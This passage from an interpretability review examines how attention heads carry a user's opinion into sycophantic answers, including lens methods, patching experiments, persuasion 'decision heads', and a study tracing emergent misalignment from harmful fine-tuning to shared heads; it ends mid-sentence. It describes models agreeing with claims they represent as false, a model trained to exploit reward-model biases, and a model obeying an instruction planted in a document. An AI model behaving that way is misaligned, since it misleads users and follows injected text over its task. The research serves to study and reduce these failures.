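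Later components may also compensate for an ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such backups replace about 70% of the lost effect, so a head that directly contributes 1.0 would seem to contribute only 0.3 when removed. The total effect is then smaller than the direct one, whereas it was larger in the example with heads A and B. Holding the later heads at their original outputs prevents compensation, and removing the main head together with its backups shows how much the model depends on the group.

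### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

Fitting a separate direction at every layer requires labelled examples. The logit lens avoids this by treating an intermediate state h as if it were the final one:

$$\text{logit lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h)\big)$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and norm is the final normalisation. For the helium question, the result shows at which layer "B" overtakes "D" at the last token. But the logit lens assumes that middle layers represent "B" along the same direction as the last layer does, and this assumption gets worse the further back one goes.

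Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens to correct for this. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. In this case, it describes how a small change to the state at layer ℓ and position t affects the final state at the same position or a later one, t′. The researchers averaged these matrices over positions and 1,000 prompts:

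$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{Jacobian lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, h)\big)$$

Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix turns the Jacobian lens into the logit lens. The two agree closely in the last few layers, but the Jacobian lens also gives readable results in earlier ones.

The Jacobian lens averages over later positions, so it ranks the words that a state makes the model more likely to say at some point, not just next. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. The lens ranked "orange" first at several layers, although the output never mentioned fruit. In a model trained to cater to the biases of reward models, the words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens's rankings.

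The lens also supplies a direction at every layer for each word in the vocabulary, which researchers can use for projections, steering or ablation. They can also apply the lens to a direction they have already fitted, to see which words rank highest. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) did this with directions that separate a model's usual assistant persona from other roles. Words related to assistance ranked highest on the assistant side in most of the 31 languages. The same check on a "sycophancy" direction might show that it mostly represents apologies or answer letters.

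Both lenses describe a state in single tokens, and no token means "the user prefers (B)". A high rank for "B" could reflect the user's opinion, the model's own answer or just a mention of the letter. The logit lens also misses information that early layers store in a different format and anything the model will use only later. The Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers lack such content or the lens fails to read it. They found that the lens can also miss information that the model uses automatically. When Claude had to continue a passage in the past tense, it used the right tense, but the word "past" appeared in the lens only when the question was about time.

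The averaging can also hide effects that vary between contexts. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average Jacobian need not resemble the Jacobian of any actual prompt. They prove that the lens favours directions whose effects are large, persist over later tokens and are similar across contexts. If a direction raises the logit for "B" in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, its average effect on that logit is zero, however strong the effect is in each context. The influence of a user's opinion could well depend on context in this way.

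The two lenses, like probes, don't show that the model uses the information, and *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) treats its own Jacobian-lens results as descriptive only. Gurnee and colleagues did intervene. They swapped the "soccer" direction for the "rugby" one after Claude had chosen a sport, and Claude reported rugby. But neither lens identifies the heads that wrote the information. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* describes the Jacobian lens as a tool for finding variables, not the algorithm that computes them. A lens can help with the third step of a trace, but finding the heads still takes decomposition and patching.

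### Tracing emergent misalignment to attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used a direction as the target for patching. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. An AI judge scored the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence. On 168 questions outside the training topics, the three models gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time.

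To find a direction, Haseeb and Tahir used 50 prompts, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer, then took the difference between the aligned and misaligned means at every layer of each model. They then compared the fine-tuned models with the original at the last token of ten other prompts. At layer 23 of 36, fine-tuning had increased the cosine with the direction by 0.07 to 0.09 on average, and it rose for every prompt in all three models.

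They chose this layer as the target and checked that steering along its direction produced more misaligned answers. The number rose from 12 to 17 of 20 in the medical model, from 7 to 10 of 20 in the financial model, and from 30 to 48 of 80 in the sports model.

Next, they copied the output of one head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how much the cosine at layer 23 increased. They ranked all 368 heads in the earlier layers by total effect on the target. Three heads were in the top five for every model: heads 1 and 4 in layer 21 and head 3 in layer 18. Random selections would almost never overlap this much. Copying the top five heads together reproduced about 22% of the fine-tuned shift in the medical model, 48% in the financial model and 52% in the sports model.

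For the behavioural test, the researchers reversed the replacement. While a fine-tuned model wrote its answers, they replaced the outputs of its five leading heads with the original model's. They generated 16 answers to each of nine new prompts. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads, matched to the five leading heads in the number per layer.

| Share of misaligned answers | Medical | Financial | Sports |
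|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Five leading heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Five random heads replaced (average) | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The leading heads reduced misalignment more than any random set did in all three models, and the number of coherent answers rose slightly. The evidence is weakest for the medical model, where the advantage over random heads was 10.6 percentage points (95% interval 1.7 to 20.2).

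Haseeb and Tahir also transferred the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another. They measured how strongly the receiving model preferred fixed misaligned answers to aligned ones, and converted this to a recovery score, where 0 is the preference with the original model's head outputs and 1 is the preference with the receiving model's own. The six transfers scored between 0.59 and 1.19 on average, so the heads are partly interchangeable. On one of the nine prompts, restoring the three heads' original outputs made the misaligned answer more likely in all three models, so the heads' effect was not always harmful.

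The main result is a large change in freely written answers, and it doesn't depend on what the direction represents. Its main weakness is that the 144 answers per condition came from only nine questions, on which the fine-tuned models were misaligned more often than on the larger set of 168. All the models also came from one small base model with 3 billion parameters, with only one training run per topic.

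The direction itself is harder to interpret because, as Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge, it may encode the style or content of the answers as well as their misalignment. It also came from tokens in the answers, while the ranking used the last token of the prompt, where the same vector may represent something different. The medical model wrote both answers in every pair, so the three directions might resemble each other partly because they came from the same texts. That would make the overlap between the rankings less surprising.

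The random heads matched the leading ones by layer, but not by how much fine-tuning had changed their outputs. Replacing five heads that had changed a lot would undo more of the fine-tuning than replacing five that had hardly changed, even if the direction were meaningless. A better control would replace the other heads whose outputs had changed most. If that reduced misalignment just as much, the direction would have added little to the search.

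The study also doesn't identify a circuit in the usual sense, because it didn't trace the paths into or between the heads. Fine-tuning can change a head's output by altering the head itself or its input. The three shared heads might therefore only pass on a signal that earlier MLPs or heads produce. Running the fine-tuned heads on the original model's residual stream, and the original heads on the fine-tuned model's, would help separate these possibilities.

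## How a user's opinion reaches the answer

Chen and colleagues traced how the user's "(B)" in the helium question reaches the last token in three models, and found two stages. First, a few attention heads bring the opinion to the last token. Then other heads in later layers retrieve an answer from the options, and the opinion biases which answer they retrieve.

### Three versions of each question

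Chen and colleagues wrote three prompts for every question. In one example, the model answers (D) to the plain prompt and (B) to the prompt with the user's opinion. The third prompt contains no opinion but swaps the letters of helium and hydrogen, leaving their text in place, so helium becomes option (B). The model answers (B) again, which is now correct.

The swapped labels help to distinguish heads that carry the opinion from heads that only output the chosen letter. The same activation is copied from the plain run into the run with the opinion and the run with swapped labels, and the effects are compared. A head that helps to output the letter should matter in both runs, because the output changes in the same way, while a head that carries the opinion should matter only in the run with the opinion.

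Chen and colleagues took questions from 15 science, medical and engineering subjects. They kept only those that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly and for which it still chose the correct text when they swapped letters or texts. This excluded questions where the model had only memorised a letter. On 32.8% of the remaining questions, at least one of the three possible wrong user opinions changed the model's answer. They traced only these questions, each with the opinion that had the strongest effect. Because the model changes its answer in every traced example, the results don't show how it keeps its answer when a user disagrees.

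### The opinion arrives before the answer

The logit lens shows no preference among the four letters at the last token through layer 16, where the correct letter has a probability of 0.23, slightly below the 0.25 expected by chance. From layer 17, the probability rises sharply for the correct letter in the plain run and for the user's letter in the run with the opinion.

An earlier paper, *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), found much the same. It compared prompts with and without an opinion and found that Llama's preferences diverged around layers 16 to 19. It also changed the model's answers by patching, but at layer 32, the last one, where the state practically determines the letter. This result therefore doesn't show where the opinion enters. The logit lens can't show this either, because it detects only information already in the form of an output token.

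Chen and colleagues looked for the opinion by patching the whole residual stream at the last token from the plain run into the other two, one layer at a time. They measured the effect with the recovery score described above. In the swapped run, the score stayed near zero through layer 16 and jumped at layer 17. In the run with the opinion, the score began to rise around layer 12.

For several layers, then, the last token's state already contains a signal that will push the answer towards (B), although the logit lens still shows no preference. Chen and colleagues call the arrival of this signal opinion registration, and the later step, in which an answer becomes readable, answer retrieval. The boundary between the two steps doesn't depend much on how it is defined. They set it at the last layer where the median score in the swapped run stays below 0.1, but any threshold from 0.05 to 0.13 gives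 the same layer. A criterion based on individual prompts also gives that layer, since no patch up to layer 16 restored even half of the original preference on any prompt.

### Opinion heads and answer retrieval heads

Chen and colleagues next patched the output of one head at a time. Several heads before layer 17 had large effects in the run with the opinion but little effect in the swapped run. They call the ten strongest of these the "opinion heads". From layer 17 on, the heads with large effects in one run also had large effects in the other, and the ten strongest of these are the "answer retrieval heads".

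Across all the early heads, the effects in the two runs correlated only weakly (r = 0.26), compared with 0.85 for the late heads. The strong correlation is good evidence that the same late heads retrieve the answer whether or not the user has given an opinion. The weak correlation is less informative than it seems, because Chen and colleagues defined the early layers as those where replacing the entire state hardly affects the swapped run, so a single head in those layers was unlikely to have much effect in that run. The more important finding is that some of these early heads have large effects once the prompt contains an opinion.

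Linear probes on the heads' outputs support the distinction. When the prompt includes an opinion, the opinion heads' outputs reveal the user's letter but little about the correct one. Without an opinion, they reveal little about either. The answer retrieval heads encode the correct letter without an opinion and the user's letter with one. But on these questions the user's letter is always the model's final answer, so a probe alone can't show which of the two a head encodes. Probing the opinion heads on questions where the model resisted the opinion would settle this. If they still encoded the user's letter, they would be carrying the opinion and not an early version of the decision.

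In Llama, patching the outputs of four opinion heads with those from the plain run reduced the sycophancy rate from 100% to 13.5%. The signal is less concentrated in the other two models.

| Model | Last layer before the answer is readable | Sycophancy after patching the leading heads | Largest accuracy gain from ablating one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 of 32 | 13.5% (four heads) | 44 points |
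| Mistral-7B | 17 of 32 | 18.6% (ten heads) | 16 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27 of 42 | 23.0% (ten heads), 13.1% (twenty) | 18 points |

The last column shows the accuracy gain on prompts with the wrong opinion. Accuracy on these prompts starts at zero because of how the researchers chose the questions. Ablating a single head lowered accuracy on the plain prompts by at most 6 points in all three models. In Llama, ablating a few opinion heads together removed most of the sycophancy and left accuracy on the plain prompts nearly unchanged.

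The patching evidence is stronger than the ablation evidence. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) proposes that an ablation supports a causal claim only if its effect exceeds that of matched control heads on held-out data. Chen and colleagues ordered their heads by how well ablating each one alone worked, and they did not report ablating random heads from the same layers. This is less of a problem for the patching evidence, because they patched every head in the model and the opinion heads stood out from the rest.

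Other papers locate the effect elsewhere. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo) studies groups of models that pass messages to one another. It finds that a similar switch from correct to incorrect answers comes from attention in layers 14 to 18, with almost no contribution from the MLPs. *Belief Without Justification* (Noël) instead attributes sycophancy to a single MLP weight matrix in ten of eleven models. Both could be right if attention heads carry the user's opinion forward and an MLP then converts it into a preference. That would also explain why intervening on either one works, but nobody has yet tested the two accounts together on the same questions.

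### What the opinion heads carry

The opinion heads might only copy the letter "B" from the user's sentence. Chen and colleagues tested this by repeating the head-by-head patching in four other settings and comparing the early heads' effects with those in the original setting.

| Setting | Correlation with the original effects | Shared heads among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form trivia questions, with no letters | 0.85 | 8 |
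| Opinion given in a second turn, after a correct answer | 0.73 | 8 |
| Opinion that describes the answer without naming it | 0.86 | 8 |
| "Are you sure?", with no alternative answer | 0.27 | 4 |

In the third and most informative setting, the user describes hydrogen without naming it, saying that the answer is "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". The description shares no content words with the option, so a head can't connect the two by copying a word. None of the ten heads met both criteria for an induction head, a common type of head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it.

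Chen and colleagues then tested whether the heads carry the answer or a reference to it, such as "the option that the user named". They took two unrelated trivia questions, each with its own wrong opinion, and copied a head's output from one into the other. If the output contained the first question's wrong answer, the model should become more likely to give that answer to the second question. Answer retrieval heads had this effect, but the effect of opinion heads was only about a fifth as large, which suggests that opinion heads mainly carry a reference. The comparison would be fairer if it accounted for how strongly each head affects its own question, since a weaker head will have less effect on other questions too.

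If the last token held only a reference to the user's chosen option, that would explain the gap between layers 12 and 16. The token would already contain the information that the user has picked an option, but the model would still have to look that option up. The answer retrieval heads would then read from hydrogen instead of helium, much as persuasive text can redirect attention.

"Are you sure?" works differently because the user names no alternative. Some of the heads that make the model switch answers here have the opposite effect when the user proposes an answer. In the second turn, several of them encode the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that they suppress it. This is plausible because replacing the heads' outputs with those from the first turn helps restore the correct answer, but a probe can't show whether a head promotes or suppresses the answer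 it encodes. Projecting the heads' outputs onto the correct answer's unembedding vector would test this directly, at least for effects that don't pass through later layers. Genadi and colleagues also studied this setting when they found heads that attend to the user's doubt, so those heads and the opinion heads may belong to separate mechanisms.

### Heads that signal an error

Pandey (2026) argues in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* that the model detects the user's mistake, which nothing in the account so far has shown. Pandey distinguishes blind agreement, in which the model doesn't tell right opinions from wrong ones, from a process in which it detects the error but other components override that signal.

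Pandey asked twelve open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, questions of the form "I believe the answer to [question] is [answer]. Am I correct?" Half of the opinions were right and half were wrong. A second set of prompts asked whether a statement was true or false, with no user opinion. For each task, Pandey scored every head by how much its average output at the last token differed between the right and wrong versions:

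$$w_h = \big\lVert W_O\,(\bar{v}_{\text{wrong}} - \bar{v}_{\text{right}}) \big\rVert$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the attention-weighted mixture of values in head h, averaged over prompts. The score measures only the size of the difference and not its direction.

The two rankings overlapped heavily. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads for the user's opinions were also in the top 15 for plain statements, even though the facts were different. Chance would produce about one. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%. Some overlap is normal even for unrelated tasks. Comparisons with sentiment and topic tasks produced 4 to 7 times as much overlap as chance, while the overlap between the two rankings in Gemma was 12 times chance.

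Silencing these 13 heads in Gemma raised the rate of agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on the true-or-false task went from 69% to 70%. As a control, Pandey silenced other heads with output matrices of the same size. This shifted the model's preference for agreeing by 0.61 logits, compared with 3.91 for the shared heads. In the larger Gemma-2-27B, removing the direction that separates wrong from right opinions raised agreement from 10.5% to 100%.

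These results are good evidence that something in the Gemma models restrains agreement with false claims. The heads may not detect the error themselves, however. In Gemma-2-2B, they attended to the same punctuation and template words whether the opinion was right or wrong, but the values they copied differed. Earlier components must therefore have already compared the opinion with the facts, and the heads pass on the result.

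Pandey concludes that the heads control deference and not knowledge, because the model does the true-or-false task just as well without them. But Pandey chose these heads partly because they respond to false statements in that task. Either other heads can take over, or the model doesn't use the signal in these heads to judge statements. In the second case, sycophancy would not override the process the model uses to recognise other falsehoods.

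### Why the two ablations have opposite effects

Ablating the heads that Chen and colleagues found makes a model less sycophantic, but ablating the heads that Pandey found makes Gemma more sycophantic. Most of the difference comes from the prompts compared to find the heads. Chen and colleagues compared prompts with and without an opinion, which selects heads that carry the opinion. Pandey's prompts all contained an opinion, so its presence cancels out and the comparison selects heads that track whether the opinion is true. Chen and colleagues likewise write that Pandey's heads probably reflect truthfulness rather than the user's opinion.

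The two signals could compete within the same decision. Suppose the model agrees whenever the pull of the user's opinion exceeds its internal objection:

| Question | Pull of the opinion | Objection | Result | Without the opinion signal | Without the objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known fact | 2 | 3 | Resists | Resists | Agrees |
| Obscure fact | 2 | 1 | Agrees | Resists | Agrees |

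Removing the opinion signal can change the answer only when the model gives in to the user, and removing the objection matters only when it resists. Chen and colleagues selected questions on which the model gave in, so their ablation could only lower the rate of sycophancy. Gemma-2-2B resisted on 72% of Pandey's prompts, so the rate had plenty of room to rise there.

This explanation fits Gemma, but it fits Pandey's other models less well. In Qwen3-8B, silencing the shared heads lowered sycophancy by 61 percentage points. The model had agreed with every wrong opinion beforehand, so the rate couldn't have risen, but silencing heads that carried only an objection signal wouldn't have lowered it either. The shared heads in that model may also carry the user's opinion. Silencing a head removes everything it writes, and Pandey's score doesn't distinguish between heads that promote agreement and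 heads that oppose it. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the outputs of the 57 shared heads with their averages had no clear effect on sycophancy, which Pandey attributes to backup pathways.

Another of Pandey's experiments is hard to reconcile with a simple objection signal, even in Gemma-2-2B. When Pandey ablated every attention head and then restored only the two highest-ranked shared heads, the model became about as sycophantic as it had been originally. If those heads only carried a signal to object to false claims, restoring them should not bring agreement back. But a model without its other attention heads is far from its normal state, so this result is weak evidence about what the heads usually do.

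The most direct comparison would use Llama-3.1-8B, which both studies examined. Chen and colleagues don't say whether their ten opinion heads overlap with Pandey's. Pandey's causal evidence is weak in this model. When Pandey ranked the model's heads by patching instead of by the size of their outputs, only 3 of the top 15 were the same for opinions and plain statements, compared with 10 in Gemma-2-2B. Silencing each group of heads on the same questions, including some where the user is right, would show whether the two signals compete.

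### Whether the model knows that the user is wrong

"Knows" can mean that the model gives the right answer when nobody pressures it, and the evidence supports using the word in this sense. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes a test in which two models had to choose between a false claim and its correction, outside the conversation where a user had pressed the claim on them. Both chose the correction more than 98% of the time. Even for claims they had immediately given in to, they did so more than 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues' selection of questions guarantees much the same result.

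Pandey makes a stronger claim in the title, that the model represents the error while it is agreeing. A correct answer in another context doesn't establish this, because context may change what the model represents as true. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of Google's Gemini, which was given a system prompt stating that it was Qwen, a different model, and seemed to believe it. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information represented as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), adopting a persona only partly shifted the model's internal representation of truth. A user's opinion could similarly leave the model partly believing the opinion it agrees with.

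Pandey's averages don't show whether an error signal is present when the model agrees with a wrong opinion, because they combine those prompts with ones where it rejected the opinion. Gemma-2-2B rejected 72% of the wrong opinions, so a signal that appeared only in those cases could still produce a large average difference. Qwen3-8B provides better evidence because it agreed with every wrong opinion in the test. A probe trained to separate wrong from right opinions in Qwen also separated false from true statements, with an AUROC of 0.85, so some information about the error was present even though the model agreed. But Qwen scored only 50% on the true-or-false task, no better than guessing, so the information didn't help it there either.

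Pandey also used the logit lens to look for the override itself, comparing prompts where the model resisted with prompts where it gave in. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap between the two groups peaked in layer 19 of 26 and then shrank by more than half. Pandey takes this as a sign that the model computes the correct answer and later overrides it. However, the gap doesn't show which answer the model favoured in the middle layers on the prompts where it gave in, and it might have favoured agreement throughout. To establish an override, the logit lens would have to show the model favouring the correct answer on those prompts and then switching to the user's. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap was largest in the final layer, so even the indirect evidence, a gap that shrinks in later layers, was missing.

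The multiple-choice studies did track the correct answer in sycophantic runs and found no such crossover. Wang and colleagues report that with an opinion in the prompt, Llama "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". Chen and colleagues' answer retrieval heads also seem to fetch the user's answer from the start, instead of fetching the correct one and then replacing it. These results don't rule out an error signal at another token or in a form the logit lens can't read. The tasks also differ, because "Am I correct?" requires the model to judge the user's claim, while a multiple-choice question only requires it to pick an option.

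Sycophantic answers do not seem to share one general signal with ordinary false statements. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on true and false statements in Llama-3.3-70B. The probes transferred well between five kinds of truth, including facts about the world, logic and fiction, but were barely better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55) on answers that the model had changed to agree with a user. Genadi and colleagues also found limited overlap between their sycophancy direction and earlier truth directions.

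A single probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, and Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists. But such a probe can succeed without a shared signal. Suppose the model marks false statements along one coordinate and sycophantic answers along another. The vector (1, 1) detects both, even though the two signals have nothing in common. In the steering experiments, directions specific to one kind of truth raised the model's confidence in correct answers, while the general direction slightly reduced performance. Ying and colleagues accept that the general direction may play no causal role in truthful answers.

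Pandey replies that ordinary probes pick up details specific to each task, whereas a difference of means isolates what the tasks share, and cites a transfer AUROC of 0.83 in Gemma-2-2B. But the appendix describes the probe behind this figure as a logistic regression on the residual stream, the kind of probe Pandey blames for the earlier failures. The same method reached only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A more likely explanation for the disagreement is that the probes had different targets. Pandey's probe separates wrong from right opinions before the model has replied, while Ying and colleagues' probes read the reply and predict whether it is dishonest. A model could represent the user's claim as false without representing its own agreement as a lie, so the first kind of probe could transfer where the second fails.

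*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets out four criteria for calling an internal representation a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. Pandey's signal is reasonably accurate in several models. It clearly influences behaviour in Gemma, but the effect reverses in Qwen3-8B, and Ying and colleagues' results count against uniformity. None of these experiments tests whether the signal is coherent, for example whether it marks a claim as false and its negation as true under the same pressure from a user. The evidence supports a weaker claim than Pandey's title, namely that several models contain information that separates users' wrong opinions from right ones, and that in some of them this information restrains agreement. It remains unknown whether the information is present each time a model gives in.

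### Agreement as a response to new information

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) raise a possibility that fits neither of Pandey's two accounts. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, they argue that a sycophantic model treats the user's statement as evidence and gives it too much weight. In tests on four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, false claims attributed to an expert or a reference work changed more answers than the same claims from the user. When the user and a more reliable source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer followed the source more often than the user.

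The models were also told that only an independent grader would see the answer. A model that had agreed only to please the user should then have gone back to its original answer, but the user's opinion had about the same effect as before. This is evidence against deliberate flattery, although the instructions in both conditions said that only factual correctness would count, which may have reduced any difference between them. A habit of agreeing learned in training could also persist when the user won't see the answer.

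To look for a shared mechanism, Shapira and colleagues identified 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B and set them to zero. The model became less sycophantic, and its general abilities hardly changed. But it also became less willing to accept corrections from experts, reference works and tools, even when its first answer had been wrong. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. When they searched again using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same, whereas repeating the original search on new examples reproduced 70–85% of the original weights. The two mechanisms therefore overlap but are not identical.

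The name "opinion heads" may be too narrow, because Chen and colleagues found early heads with similar effects when a prompt stated the wrong answer as fact rather than as the user's opinion. If these heads carry any answer suggested in the context, ablating them would also make the model ignore users who are right. Chen and colleagues' ablation tests used only wrong opinions, so they don't measure how much useful correction would be lost.

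## Changing where heads attend versus what they copy

A user's opinion can change where a later attention head reads, through the head's queries and keys, or what it copies, through the head's values. Either change can switch the model's answer from (D) to (B). Recent experiments on persuasion and steering seem to give conflicting results about which matters more.

### The same output by two routes

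Suppose a head at the last token of the helium question attends only to the two options, with attention scores of 2 for helium and 1 for hydrogen. The softmax converts these scores into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Let v be a direction along which the head writes 1 if it copies only helium and −1 if it copies only hydrogen. The head's output along v is then 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46, which favours helium.

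If the user's opinion changes the scores to 1 and 2, the weights swap and the output becomes −0.46. The head now promotes hydrogen, although the values at both options have not changed. The opinion could instead leave the weights unchanged and lower both value writes by 0.92. Because the weights add up to one, the output would also fall by 0.92.

| | Attention (helium, hydrogen) | Value writes along v | Output along v |
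|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 0.73, 0.27 | 1, −1 | 0.46 |
| Opinion changes the scores | 0.27, 0.73 | 1, −1 | −0.46 |
| Opinion changes the values | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.08, −1.92 | −0.46 |

The head's projection onto v is the same in the last two rows, but the researcher can distinguish them by freezing attention. This means running the model with the opinion while making the head use the attention weights from the run without it. Freezing attention restores the output to 0.46 if the opinion changed the scores and has no effect if it changed the values. Freezing the values has the opposite results.

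The difference also determines which direction to trace. Leaving out scaling and position encoding, a head with query q gives position j the score

$$q \cdot (W_K x_j) = x_j \cdot (W_K^{\top} q)$$

where $W_K$ is the key matrix. An earlier head can therefore attract attention to hydrogen by writing along $W_K^{\top} q$ at hydrogen's tokens. That direction may be nothing like v, so a search for heads that write the answer along v could miss the head that caused the switch.

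### Persuasive text redirects a few heads

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found a clear case of redirected attention. They used 489 four-option questions, each with nine short passages that argued for the same wrong answer by appealing to logic, credibility or emotion. In the neutral version, the user had no preferred answer. The passages made models abandon a correct answer in 34% to 63% of cases, depending on the model, even though the models' instructions put accuracy before agreement.

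Sun and colleagues then took cases where the model had switched to the promoted answer and patched in each head's output from the neutral run. In Llama-3-8B, restoring head 24 of layer 17 raised the probability of the correct answer by 47 percentage points, while restoring the next-best head raised it by 12. Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-7B also had one dominant head, and Qwen3-4B had two. They call these dominant heads "decision heads".

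In Llama, three directions account for 85% of the variation in the decision head's output. In the space spanned by these directions, the outputs form four clusters, one for each option, near the corners of a tetrahedron. Successful persuasion moves the output from the correct option's cluster to the promoted option's. The researchers describe this as a sharp jump, but they kept only cases where one option had a clear lead both with and without persuasion, which probably excluded many intermediate outputs.

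The head seems to copy the answer rather than compute it. Each option's tokens already encode which option they belong to before the head attends to them, and $W_{OV}$ copies this information with little change. Persuasion could therefore change the answer just by making the head attend to a different option. To test this, the researchers restored only the head's attention pattern and kept the values from the persuasive run. In Llama, this raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 points, almost as much as restoring the head's whole output.

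They then looked for whatever controls the attention. They approximated the score of position j as a product of three numbers:

$$\text{score}_j \approx (u_q \cdot x_{\text{last}})\; c\; (u_k \cdot x_j)$$

Here $u_q$ and $u_k$ are unit vectors and c is a constant. The first two factors are positive and the same for every option, so the option with the largest projection onto $u_k$ gets the most attention. This projection, a single number at each token, is the routing feature. The researchers fitted it to attention scores without using the model's answers. On held-out questions, the three tokens with the highest approximate scores matched the three with the highest real scores about 75–80% of the time.

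To test the feature, they removed it from every key and added a large amount of it back at one option. The last column of the table shows how often the model then chose that option; chance is 25%.

| Model | Whole output of leading head restored | Only its attention restored | Chose the option with the added feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | +47 points | +42 points | 56% |
| Gemma-3-12B | +66 points | +57 points | 76% |
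| OLMo-2-7B | +36 points | +27 points | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B | +36 points | +28 points | 90% (both heads) |

Adding random directions to the keys left the figure at about 25%, as did changing only the values. But the added amount was eight times the feature's standard deviation across options, far more than an ordinary prompt is likely to produce, so the last column shows only what the feature can do. The restored attention patterns are better evidence of how persuasion affects the model.

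### Where the routing feature comes from

To find the source of the feature, Sun and colleagues replaced the promoted answer's name in the passages with a general phrase and left the answer options unchanged. For example, "Christopher Columbus was a skilled navigator" became "A person was a skilled navigator". They kept only the edited passages that no longer changed the model's answer.

They then copied attention outputs at the options' tokens from one version to the other. This changed both the routing feature and the answer, with most of the effect coming from layers well before the decision heads. Copying the outputs of eight early heads from the nameless version into the persuasive one closed 26–63% of the gap in the correct answer's probability. Copying in the early layers had much less effect when they froze the decision heads' attention, so these layers act largely by changing where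 the decision heads attend.

The early heads attend disproportionately to the name of the promoted answer. Name tokens make up 5.5% of a passage but receive 29% of the attention that these heads direct from the promoted option's text to the passage. The passages may therefore work partly by repeating an answer rather than arguing for it. Replacing names with descriptions, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus, reduced the rate of successful persuasion from 54% to 27% in Qwen and from 47% to 34% in Llama. The same decision heads still had the largest effects, so the mechanism doesn't require the name. Testing passages that mention the wrong answer without arguing for it would show how much of the effect comes from repetition alone.

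### Repairing the key projection

If persuasion works by changing the keys that a decision head reads, a small correction to those keys might prevent it. Sun and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged and trained an addition to each decision head's key projection:

$$W_K x \;\rightarrow\; W_K x + B A^{\top} x$$

$A^{\top}$ extracts two numbers from the state x, and B converts them into a change to the key. Training rewarded attending more to the correct option than to the promoted one, and penalised changes to the model's answers on neutral prompts.

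On held-out questions, the correction raised accuracy under persuasion from 54% to 75% in Llama, from 68% to 80% in Gemma, from 49% to 90% in OLMo and from 52% to 75% in Qwen. It also raised accuracy by 9 to 45 points on a type of appeal left out of training, and the models kept at least 95% of their answers on neutral prompts. Reversing the correction's sign made the models easier to persuade, and OLMo's accuracy fell to 7%. Training the same correction on random heads in the same layers changed accuracy by less than one point. These results leave little doubt that the heads are important, although the percentages come from only 28 to 47 test questions per model.

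The repair was less precise in a task closer to web search. Llama had to choose the best of four documents, one of which contained an inserted instruction to select it. With the repair, Llama chose that document 37% of the time instead of 84%, but the repair also changed 25% of Llama's choices when no document contained such an instruction.

Another concern is that the decision heads also respond to good evidence. Sun and colleagues tested them on BBQ, the social-bias benchmark used to test ATLAS. BBQ also has longer versions of its ambiguous passages that settle the question. When they patched one head at a time from the longer version into the ambiguous one, the decision heads of Llama and Gemma had the largest effects. Patching any one of them made the model give the evidence-based answer on almost half of the questions. The persuasion tests of the repair contained only arguments for wrong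 answers, so they don't show whether a repaired model would still accept a valid correction.

### A steering vector mostly changes what heads copy

Steering seems to work differently. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied a vector for refusal, the tendency to decline a request. They added the vector at every token in one layer and examined how this affected attention heads in later layers of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B.

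Normalisation divides the steered state $x_j + \alpha s$ by its root mean square $r_j$ and also multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Writing these weights as γ and entry-by-entry multiplication as ⊙, the head output becomes

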